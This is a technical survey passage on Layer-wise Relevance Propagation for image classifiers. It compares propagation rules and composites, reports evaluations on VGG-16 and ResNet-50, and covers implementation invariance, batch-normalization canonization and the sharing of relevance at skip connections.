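Gradient × input can be unreliable in deep networks because the gradient can change erratically between similar inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied small networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random starting weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked like unrelated random numbers.

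They explain this by counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose that each of two inputs activates half of the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter of the neurons respond to both. Then a neuron active for one input has an even chance of being active for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is active for one input is also active for the other with probability $1/2^L$. Different paths have uncorrelated weight products at the start of training, so only the shared paths make the two gradients correlate. The correlation is therefore $1/2^L$, about 3 percent after five layers and 1 in 65,536 after sixteen. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the correlation can fall much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square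 root of the depth if the layers are suitably rescaled.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved this only for untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the effect. Two nearly identical photographs also share far more active neurons than the theorem assumes. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how noisy the gradient of a trained VGG-16 is. Gibaru and Nyiri's robustness measurements on that network are more direct evidence. They found that a tiny perturbation changed the LRP-0 map more than ten times as much as it changed the other maps.

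Even when its map is noisy, gradient × input correctly describes the linear region that contains the image. But that region may be so small that its slope reveals little about why the network recognized the object, and a photograph that looks the same to any viewer would have a different slope.

### The z+ rule in every layer

The z+ rule avoids this noise but loses track of the class. To see why, write one backward step as a matrix multiplication, $R^{(l)} = Z_l R^{(l+1)}$, where the entry of $Z_l$ for input $j$ and neuron $k$ is

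$$\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}.$$

For a given image, these matrices are the same for every class. Only the starting vector at the top depends on the class, with the class score in that class's entry and zeros elsewhere. The heatmap for a class is therefore one column of the product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, multiplied by the class score. If all the columns point in the same direction, all the classes have the same heatmap.

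An example with two pixels, two classes and three identical layers shows the columns moving together. Let each layer have the matrix below, divided by 3 so that its columns add up to one, as conservation requires. Its cube, before dividing by 27, is on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, two thirds of the relevance for class 1 goes to pixel 1, and two thirds of the relevance for class 2 goes to pixel 2. After three layers, pixel 1 gets 52 percent of the relevance for class 1 and pixel 2 gets 48 percent, with the shares reversed for class 2. After ten layers, the two pixels' shares differ by 1/59,049, too small a difference to see in a heatmap.

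Now replace the off-diagonal entries by negative ones, as LRP-0 allows. The columns already add up to one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & -13 \\ -13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here pixel 1 counts strongly for class 1 and against class 2, so each heatmap is almost the negative of the other. However, both cubes have eigenvalues of 27 and 1, so this product is as close to rank one as the previous one, and its columns lie almost on a single line. The heatmaps still distinguish the classes only because the signs put the two columns at opposite ends of that line.

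Signed layers have another advantage, which appears when the two kinds of layer follow each other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The signed layer has completely separated the classes again. A non-negative layer cannot do this, because every column of the new product would be a mixture of the old columns and so lie between them. Adding non-negative layers at the output end can only narrow the cone that the columns span or leave it unchanged.

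The signed example also shows a drawback of LRP-0. The total relevance is 1, but it is the difference between 14 and 13. After ten such layers, it would be the difference between 29,525 and 29,524, and a very small relative change in either amount would be larger than the total.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. A real network has a finite number of layers, and their matrices need not approach a limit, so the theorem alone does not show how close the product comes to rank one in VGG-16. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of that network's layer sizes, the columns of the product became equal to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence. A filter that covers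 a single position does not mix positions, so the columns can converge only within each position, but overlapping filters gradually spread the effect over the whole image.

Sixt and colleagues measured this in trained networks by replacing the relevance near the output with two random vectors, passing both down with the same rule and computing the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the starting vector can change only the map's scale or sign. They used 200 images on each of three networks: a six-layer network for small pictures, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. All the rules they tested reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Under z+, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network,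 which makes it hard to accept Arras, Osman and Samek's suggestion that the problem might dominate only in extremely deep networks.

The effect is just as clear in the finished heatmaps. On VGG-16, the z+ rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Scores were very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

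They suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the defect. The common image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so nobody sees the map that should have looked different. It is also easy to blame the network for an odd map. In some applications, the defect may do little harm. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features already predict the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

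*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing which input information the network used, rather than how much each input counted. It also criticizes earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. Under this interpretation, a z+ map could still reveal that a classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of its training photographs, but it could not explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", which is usually what an attribution is supposed to explain.

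### Other rules used uniformly

LRP-αβ with β above zero keeps some negative relevance, but Sixt and colleagues still found almost complete convergence with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps on VGG-16 converged less but became noisier, while those on ResNet-50 still converged considerably. No setting in these experiments avoided both convergence and noise.

LRP-γ involves a similar trade-off. With γ = 0.25, the signed layer from the example has entries of about 1.67 and −0.67 instead of 2 and −1. After three layers the shares are 6.85 and −5.85, so the classes still have opposite maps, but the amounts that cancel are about half as large as under LRP-0. As γ grows, the rule approaches z+. Neither Sixt and colleagues nor Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested a uniform γ on image networks. A later section covers searches for the best value of γ.

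A large ε instead reduces the noise by absorbing relevance in neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. These losses compound over many layers. If every layer absorbed a fifth of its relevance, less than 3 percent would be left after sixteen layers, and relevance would no longer be even approximately conserved.

The first-layer rules work worst when applied to every layer. The flat rule would give the same map for every image and class, apart from overall scale, because it uses neither weights nor activations. The w² rule would give maps that depend at most on the class, and because its shares are never negative, the maps for different classes would converge too. The box rule needs an upper bound on its inputs, which ReLU outputs do not have.

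### Different rules at different depths

Composites limit these failures by using each rule in the layers where it does the least damage. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that by 2019 it was common to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers near the output, LRP-αβ with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and the flat rule or the box rule at the pixels.

Near the output, keeping the classes apart matters most, so the rule needs to carry negative relevance. The usual objection to LRP-0, that gradients shatter, is weak there because the gradient has passed through only a few layers. Another reason to avoid LRP-αβ at the very top is that it assumes positive activations, while class scores can be negative. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it in the upper layers anyway, the maps no longer singled out the object belonging to the class.

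Convolutional layers make up most of the network's depth, so LRP-0 becomes noisy there. Kohlbrenner and colleagues argue that treating positive and negative contributions separately suits filters that respond to local features and feed into ReLUs. By the time relevance reaches these filters, the signed layers above have determined how much each part of the image should receive.

At the pixel layer, the flat rule divides relevance in a way that doesn't depend on where the pixel scale has its zero. The same concern motivates the box rule. The flat rule also controls how coarse the heatmap is. In one illustration, the researchers extended it from the first layer to the first three convolutions and then to all of them, and the map changed from fine detail to a blurred patch over the animal. How many layers should use the flat rule is partly a question of legibility, so no single answer suits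 all users.

Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, gives code with a more finely graded composite for VGG-16, which he updated in 2019 to accompany the overview by Montavon and colleagues. The code numbers the layers from the pixels upward and counts ReLU and pooling layers as well. Translated into convolutions, the settings are:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | Box rule |
| Convolutions 2 to 7 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 |
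| Convolutions 8 to 13 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 times the typical size of the layer's weighted sums |
| Three dense layers | LRP-0 |

This composite switches rules partway through the convolutions, so the rule for a layer depends on its depth as well as its type. The upper convolutions use LRP-ε, which discards weak and conflicting relevance, because LRP-0 would start to produce noise there. The layers below them use LRP-γ. During the backward pass, the code treats max-pooling layers as average-pooling layers, which spreads relevance over each window instead of sending all of it to the largest value.

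The box rule needs the minimum and maximum pixel values as the network receives them. Preprocessing for VGG-16 subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation, so red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25.

Montavon's tutorial demonstrates the settings on one photograph of a castle. The map marks the castle's outline as evidence for "castle", and a traffic sign and a roof at the side as evidence against it. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the tutorial uses 0.1 for both γ and the factor in ε. One picture cannot show that either set of values is better than the alternatives.

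### Composites tested on two image collections

Kohlbrenner and colleagues carried out the first quantitative comparison of composites with uniform rules, using two pretrained classifiers. They tested CaffeNet on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs that often show several kinds of object. Counting each class in each photograph separately gave about 15,000 cases. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each of which has a single labelled class. In both collections, people had drawn boxes around the objects.

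The researchers first checked that the classifiers rely on the objects. They replaced the pixels either inside or outside the box with average values and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. When the replaced areas were the same size, replacing the object lowered the score more than replacing the background, especially when the object was small.

They then calculated the share of positive relevance inside the box. This score is easily high for large objects, since even a map that gives every pixel the same relevance scores well when the box nearly fills the picture. A weighted version therefore divides the share by the fraction of the picture that the box covers. If the box covers a quarter of the picture and contains half of the positive relevance, the plain score is 0.5 and the weighted score is 2.

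| Rules | VOC, weighted | VOC, plain | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Uniform LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
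| Uniform z+ (α = 1) | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Equal relevance for all pixels | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

Guided backpropagation, an older method outside LRP, computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. The table gives the ImageNet score of 1.797 to the composite with α = 2, as in the paper's 2019 version. A later version labels both that row and the row with 1.702 as the uniform rule. This must be a misprint, because the study tested four composites and the later table lists only three for ImageNet.

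On Pascal VOC, every composite beat every single rule on both scores. The best composite's weighted score was 28 percent higher than that of LRP-0, the best single rule. This is good evidence that mixing rules can work better even when a single rule is defined everywhere.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The best composite still led on both scores, with a large lead over uniform LRP-0. But on the weighted score, the two composites with α = 1 were only 0.002 ahead of uniform LRP-αβ with α = 2. On the plain score, uniform LRP-αβ with α = 2, uniform z+ and guided backpropagation each beat three of the four composites. The composites' advantage came from small objects. When the box covered at most a quarter of the image, the best composite put 40 percent of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 33 percent for uniform LRP-αβ with α = 2 and 24 percent for LRP-0.

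LRP-0 was the best single rule on Pascal VOC and the worst on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its decline to the greater depth of VGG-16, which is consistent with the theory of shattered gradients. They attribute the poor scores of LRP-αβ on Pascal VOC to images containing several kinds of object, since the rule tends to highlight all of them. Both explanations fit the analysis of the rules, but the network and the dataset changed together, so separating their effects would have required testing both networks on both datasets.

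The value of a rule in one layer depended on the rules in the other layers. With α = 2, a flat first layer raised the weighted score by 0.24 and 0.11 in the two collections, but with α = 1 it lowered the score on Pascal VOC and made no difference on ImageNet. The same composite had the best weighted score in both collections, which supports using a fixed recipe. However, the composite with α = 1 and no flat layer had the best plain score on Pascal VOC.

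### Location is not faithfulness

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude from these scores, which measure where the relevance lies, that composites better represent the model's reasoning. The occlusion check only partly supports this inference. It shows that the classifiers depend more on the object than on its surroundings, but they may still use the surroundings, so an accurate map could score lower than a misleading one.

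Guided backpropagation had a plain score of 0.710 on ImageNet, against 0.714 for the best composite. Yet Sixt and colleagues found that its map on VGG-16 stayed identical when they replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers. A method whose map does not depend on the layer responsible for the final decision cannot explain that decision, however well it finds the object. When a picture contains only one prominent object, a map that highlights objects in general will score almost as well as one that responds to the class. The Pascal VOC result deserves more weight than the larger ImageNet experiment because Pascal VOC penalizes such general maps more, and guided backpropagation fell clearly behind the composites on it.

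The weighting also has a weakness, because a modest number of small objects can raise the average considerably. An object that covers 2 percent of the picture and receives 20 percent of the relevance, for example, scores 10. Both scores also leave out negative relevance, although one of the main reasons for using LRP-0 near the output is that it can carry negative relevance.

Sixt and colleagues tested the composites, again with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomizing the network's weights did change the maps, which is an improvement over uniform z+. But the change was mostly in brightness. Some parts of the picture gained relevance and others lost it, while the fine structure within each part stayed the same. Their measurements explain this, because the random starting vectors remained distinct through the dense layers, which used LRP-0, and began to align as soon as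 LRP-αβ was applied. The dense layers can therefore make the left half of the photograph more relevant to "cat", but they have almost no influence on which details within that half receive relevance.

On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem even at this coarse level. That network averages its last convolutional layer over all positions before the final classification, so every position receives the same gradient vector in the backward pass. The convolutions just below work on a 7 × 7 grid, and a few overlapping filters are enough to mix the whole grid. This kind of composite therefore depends on several dense layers at the top of the network to succeed. Kohlbrenner and colleagues could not have found this dependence by comparing CaffeNet and VGG-16, because both have such layers and are otherwise similar in design.

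Montavon's settings might do better, because LRP-ε carries negative relevance through six more convolutions before LRP-γ begins, and LRP-γ does not discard it either. Neither study tested this composite. Another proposed remedy is to subtract the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes z+ maps more specific to the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the subtracted maps still come from the same converging product.

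### Composites as software defaults

Software has turned these composites into presets. The guide to one widely applicable library, Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, describes how the program computes LRP by overwriting the gradients in PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. A user can assign rules by layer type or by the name of each layer, or choose a preset. Four of the presets closely match the composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested, so their weighted scores give some idea of how the presets compare:

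| Preset | First layer | Other convolutions | Dense layers | Score on VOC | Score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | z+ | z+ | LRP-ε | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | z+ | LRP-ε | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | LRP-αβ, α = 2 | LRP-αβ, α = 2 | LRP-ε | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | LRP-αβ, α = 2 | LRP-ε | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| EpsilonGammaBox | Box | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-ε | not tested | not tested |

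EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat had the highest weighted score in both collections, but a newcomer is more likely to meet a different preset. A Zennit tutorial for VGG and ResNet demonstrates LRP with EpsilonPlusFlat. detoxai, another Python package, offers several of the same presets and uses EpsilonPlus by default. Both EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonPlus apply z+, the rule whose maps converge fastest, to the convolutions. There may be good reasons to prefer z+, such as smoother heatmaps, but the localization scores don't support that choice.

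EpsilonGammaBox resembles Montavon's composite but applies LRP-γ to the upper convolutions, where Montavon applies LRP-ε. An example in Zennit's guide sets ε to 0.000001 for dense layers, which makes the rule practically the same as LRP-0, whereas Montavon's ε is a quarter of the typical weighted sum and absorbs a noticeable amount of relevance. Zennit also treats max-pooling differently, sending all the relevance to the largest value in each window. The user still has to supply the lowest and highest pixel values for the box rule, because they depend on how the data is scaled.

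Sarpong and Commey list modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that can make an attribution fail, and want papers to state such choices. For LRP on an image network, a complete statement would have to include the rule for each layer, the values of ε and γ, and how pooling is handled.

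## Batch normalization, skip connections and equivalent networks

VGG-16 is a plain chain of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling layers. Most image networks designed after it also contain batch normalization and skip connections. After training, batch normalization only multiplies the values in each channel by one fixed number and adds another, and a skip connection ends in a sum of two terms. LRP still has trouble with these simple operations, because most of its rules can give different relevance scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

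### Equal functions with unequal attributions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Implementation invariance requires that such networks always receive identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, without reference to the layers in between. They also worry that, without this property, an explanation could depend on arbitrary starting values, since training may arrive at either set of weights if an architecture can represent one function with two different sets.

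Splitting one linear step in two is enough to break the demand. Take a neuron that computes $y = x_1$ and gives a second input, $x_2$, a weight of zero. The same function can pass through two hidden neurons without ReLUs:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The second input enters twice, and its two contributions cancel. When both inputs are 1, the hidden values are 2 and 1, and the output is 1 in both versions. The table lists the relevance of the two inputs.

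| Rule | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | (0.8, 0) | (0.71, 0.07) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| w² | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |

Because $h_2$ lowers the output, the z+ rule assigns all the relevance to $h_1$ and then divides it between the two inputs of $h_1$. The cancellation therefore does not happen in the backward pass. If $x_2$ were 9 instead of 1, it would receive 90 percent of the relevance even though it cannot influence the output.

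*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same technique to VGG19, which is slightly deeper than VGG-16. The test disconnects a class score from part of the image, so any relevance in that part is an error. An extra linear layer then reconnects those features through pairs of neurons that cancel in the next layer. The network's function stays the same, but the z+ rule moves nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

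LRP-0 passes the test in the table because it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, and the gradient depends only on the function. It keeps this property only if the denominators include the biases. Sundararajan and colleagues' own counterexample illustrates the condition:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

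The two networks are equivalent, and both output 1 at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$. With the biases included, LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevances of (3, −1) in both networks. Without them, it assigns (1.5, −0.5) in the first and (2, −1) in the second.

Sarpong and Commey write that LRP is implementation-invariant only for the standard rules applied to specific families of architecture. This holds for LRP-0 on ReLU networks, but not for LRP-γ, which they also list among the common rules and which is not implementation-invariant on two linear layers. Invariance can also fail in attention layers, where You and colleagues found that reordering the matrix products alone changed the attributions.

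LRP-0 would be the universal rule if invariance were the only concern, but it produces the noisiest maps in deep networks. Sundararajan and colleagues instead propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. They cite a theorem that only methods that accumulate gradients along a path, such as this one, always satisfy invariance, completeness, linearity and zero attribution for inputs that the function ignores. An LRP rule can have all four properties only where it reproduces such a method. LRP-0 does so in a ReLU network without biases, because the gradient there is constant along the line from zero to the input.

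Samek and colleagues accept the dependence on structure in order to avoid shattered gradients. They say the backward pass must take the specifics of each layer into account. That is defensible, but it requires someone to decide what the structure is, and batch normalization makes this decision hard to avoid.

### Three ways to treat batch normalization

During training, batch normalization standardizes each channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples. Afterwards it uses stored values $\mu$ and $\sigma$, along with a learned scale $s$ and shift $t$:

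$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = s\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t.$$

The backward pass can skip batch normalization and pass the relevance on unchanged. It can also treat batch normalization as a separate layer with one input and a bias, or merge it with the neighbouring weighted sum and apply the rule to the result.

A neuron with two inputs of 1 and weights of 2 and −3 has a weighted sum of −1. If batch normalization subtracts a mean of −3 and changes nothing else, the result is 2. The ReLU lets this value through, and the relevance to distribute is also 2.

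| Treatment | LRP-0: inputs | LRP-0: bias | z+: inputs | z+: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | (−4, 6) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Own layer | (2, −3) | 3 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Merged | (2, −3) | 3 | (0.8, 0) | 1.2 |

Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero raises it by 3. Skipping the normalization therefore reverses the signs under LRP-0, because the rule divides by the neuron's own sum, which is negative, while the normalized value is positive. Under z+, the separate normalization layer blocks all relevance, because the weighted sum contributes negatively to the output and only the bias contributes positively.

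A negative scale $s$ causes a different error. It reverses the sign of every weight, so a z+ pass that skips the normalization assigns relevance to the inputs that lower the output instead of those that raise it.

LRP-0 gives the same result whether batch normalization is merged into the adjacent linear layer or treated separately, as invariance requires, but z+ does not. The trouble with batch normalization is thus mostly the general problem of splitting one linear step into several, which arises in this form in nearly every residual network.

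Earlier image networks used a kind of normalization that is harder for LRP to handle. It divides each activation by a quantity computed from its neighbours, and because this divisor changes with every image, it cannot be merged into fixed weights. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) extended LRP to these layers. They classify the operation as a product-type nonlinearity, which the rules for weighted sums do not cover.

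### Rewriting the network

Canonization replaces a network with an equivalent one to which the established rules apply. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) describes it as using the fact that rule-based attributions depend on how the network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence a defect, but it is useful here because the analyst can choose the implementation.

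Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, derive the two basic cases. If the normalization directly follows a weighted sum, as in ResNet and the usual normalized version of VGG-16, it merges into the preceding layer:

$$w'_{jk} = \frac{s_k}{\sigma_k}\, w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = \frac{s_k}{\sigma_k}\,(b_k - \mu_k) + t_k.$$

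If it stands directly before a weighted sum, it merges into the following layer:

$$w'_{jk} = \frac{s_j}{\sigma_j}\, w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} \Big(t_j - \frac{s_j \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big).$$

Padding complicates the second case for convolutions. At the edge of an image, a convolution fills the missing positions with zeros, and the original network adds these zeros after the normalization. The merged bias is correct only where every input position was normalized, so it has to take different values near the edges.

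DenseNet needs a third step. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block and applies normalization, ReLU and convolution in that order. Merging backwards is impossible because several later layers use the same outputs, each with its own normalization. Merging forwards is blocked by the ReLU. The two operations can change places, however. Let $\theta = \mu - t\sigma/s$ be the value that the normalization maps to zero. Then

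$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(a)) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{BN}(\max(a, \theta)) & \text{if } s > 0, \\ \mathrm{BN}(\min(a, \theta)) & \text{if } s < 0. \end{cases}$$

The normalization now stands directly before the convolution, and the second pair of formulas applies.

As a side effect of this exchange, a neuron that the ReLU would have set to zero now outputs $\theta$, and the bias of the next layer compensates. If $\theta$ is 2 and the merged weight is 1, the inactive neuron contributes 2 and the bias −2. The z+ rule drops the −2 and assigns the inactive neuron some relevance, which leaves less for the active ones. One could instead subtract $\theta$ before an ordinary ReLU and move only the scale into the convolution, which keeps the inactive neuron at zero. Both networks compute the same function as the original, so "canonical" is a slightly misleading name for a network that the analyst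 still picks from several equivalent ones.

Canonization also does not restore invariance in general. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the two-layer example above each had a ReLU, and the inputs came from earlier ReLUs. The ReLUs on $h_1$ and $h_2$ would never change a value, but a program that merges only adjacent linear steps could not merge the two layers.

### Sharing relevance at a skip connection

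In a residual network, a block's output is the sum of a skip branch $h_s$ and a residual branch $h_m$. This sum can be treated as a layer with two inputs and weights of 1, so the ordinary rules apply to it. But they give different results when the branches have opposite signs. This happens often in ResNet because the skip branch usually carries ReLU outputs, which are never negative, while the residual branch ends in batch normalization and can take either sign.

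Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose two ways of splitting the relevance. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting divides it by absolute size:

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R.$$

Suppose the skip branch contributes 3, the residual branch −2, and the sum has a relevance of 1:

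| Rule | Skip branch | Residual branch |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio-based | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The ratio-based split divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, which Bach and colleagues had used as an example of an explanation that conserves relevance but makes no sense. It gives the residual branch a positive share even when that branch reduces the feature. When both branches are positive, it gives the same result as LRP-0 and z+.

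Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50, which has sixteen blocks with skip connections. In most blocks the skip branch copies its input, and in the others it applies a linear projection to adjust the dimensions. They applied the z+ rule to the convolutions, pooling and dense layers and let relevance pass through batch normalization unchanged. Finally, they rounded the heatmap to eight levels, a step they call heat quantization, because the raw maps concentrated too much relevance on irrelevant regions.

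The evaluation used 1,000 images from each of two collections, ImageNet and a set of photographs covering 200 bird species. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, and measures the area under the class probability curve. A deletion test removes pixels in the same order. The main score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

| Method | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
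| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.582 | 0.545 |
| Score-CAM | 0.457 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.371 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| Conventional LRP | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.006 | −0.011 |

The new method clearly beat Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which build a coarse map from the activations of a late convolutional layer. Its treatment of skip connections accounts for only a small part of the lead. On ImageNet, a variant that sent no relevance through the plain-copy branches still scored 0.510 with either way of splitting relevance at the projections. Sending relevance through those branches as well raised the score to 0.517 with symmetric splitting and to 0.545 with ratio-based splitting.

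Heat quantization mattered more. Without it, one variant's score fell from 0.510 to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM's. This is odd, because the insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, and rounding can create ties but never reverse the order of two pixels. The gain must therefore come from how the tests order tied pixels, which has nothing to do with their relevance. Perhaps tied pixels enter or leave the picture in connected patches, which would produce more natural images than scattered dots do.

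Otsuki and colleagues also confirmed on 100 images that the relevance at each of three depths summed to the predicted probability, but symmetric splitting would pass that check too. Comparing heatmaps for different classes would have been more informative, since Sixt and colleagues had found that z+ maps on ResNet-50 hardly depend on the class.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead normalizes the contributions of a skip connection's two branches before adding them, because branches of unequal magnitude cause artifacts in the heatmap. It traces most of these artifacts to the projections, which use a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2. This convolution uses only one position in four, so the backward pass must spread a small map over a larger grid. The best way to share relevance at a skip connection may therefore differ even within one network, depending on whether the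 branch copies or shrinks its input.

### Canonized networks in experiments

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging batch normalization with skipping it, using z+ in the hidden layers and the box rule at the pixels. They judged the heatmaps by eye and found merging better for convolutional networks on handwritten digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

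Canonization failed on fully connected networks for the digits. The network without batch normalization had usable heatmaps and an accuracy of 97.8 percent. The one with batch normalization was almost as accurate, at 97.4 percent, but its heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the picture whether or not the researchers merged the normalization. After merging, the two networks differ only in their weights and biases. Canonization made the rules applicable, but they still worked badly. The merged biases may be part of the reason, since the theory behind z+ requires biases of zero or less, and merging does not ensure this.

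*Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* measured the effect of canonization, which earlier work had judged by eye, and found that it improved explanations on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues then extended the comparison in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, developing canonizations for building blocks of VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet, DenseNet and relation networks, which answer questions about pictures. They measured the effect on several explanation methods and used the same measures to search for better settings of those methods.

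Merging batch normalization does not turn every block into a weighted sum. In EfficientNet, for example, squeeze-and-excitation gates still multiply whole channels by computed factors after the merger.

Canonization also does not determine which parameters a rule should use. Under LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes down 2 positive units and 1 negative unit for every unit of relevance, so the absolute amount can triple at each layer even though the total stays the same. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) proves an upper bound on the positive relevance. The bound does not depend on the weights, but it grows exponentially with depth, and faster for larger β. In the paper's experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high, in networks including ResNet-50 and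 a newer EfficientNet.

### Other rules or other networks

These difficulties may mean that newer networks need their own rules. Guillemot and colleagues mention earlier work that took this approach, testing several decompositions of batch normalization on MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet and then proposing a dedicated rule. Alternatively, the old rules may be adequate if the network is rewritten first.

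Applying the z+ rule to a layer merged with batch normalization is the same as applying one particular rule to the original two layers, and that rule could be written down without changing the network. Merging still takes less work, because one merger serves every propagation rule, whereas a dedicated formula has to be worked out for each. It also removes an arbitrary boundary between two linear steps, which would be hard to defend as part of the model's reasoning. Batch normalization is therefore weak evidence that different layers need different rules.

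Canonization cannot remove the addition in a skip connection, because the two branches reach it through different computations, and the choice between a signed and an unsigned split of relevance remains. Canonizing DenseNet can also assign relevance to inactive neurons, which is a reason not to assume that canonization is always safe. Whether and how to rewrite a network is another setting to test alongside the propagation rules.

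Newer architectures limit the rewriting approach further. ConvNeXt keeps ResNet's convolutions and skip connections but, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes, replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, and batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input. Its learned scale and shift can merge into the next layer, but the division by the standard deviation cannot, so it is more like the renormalization layers of 2016 than like batch normalization.

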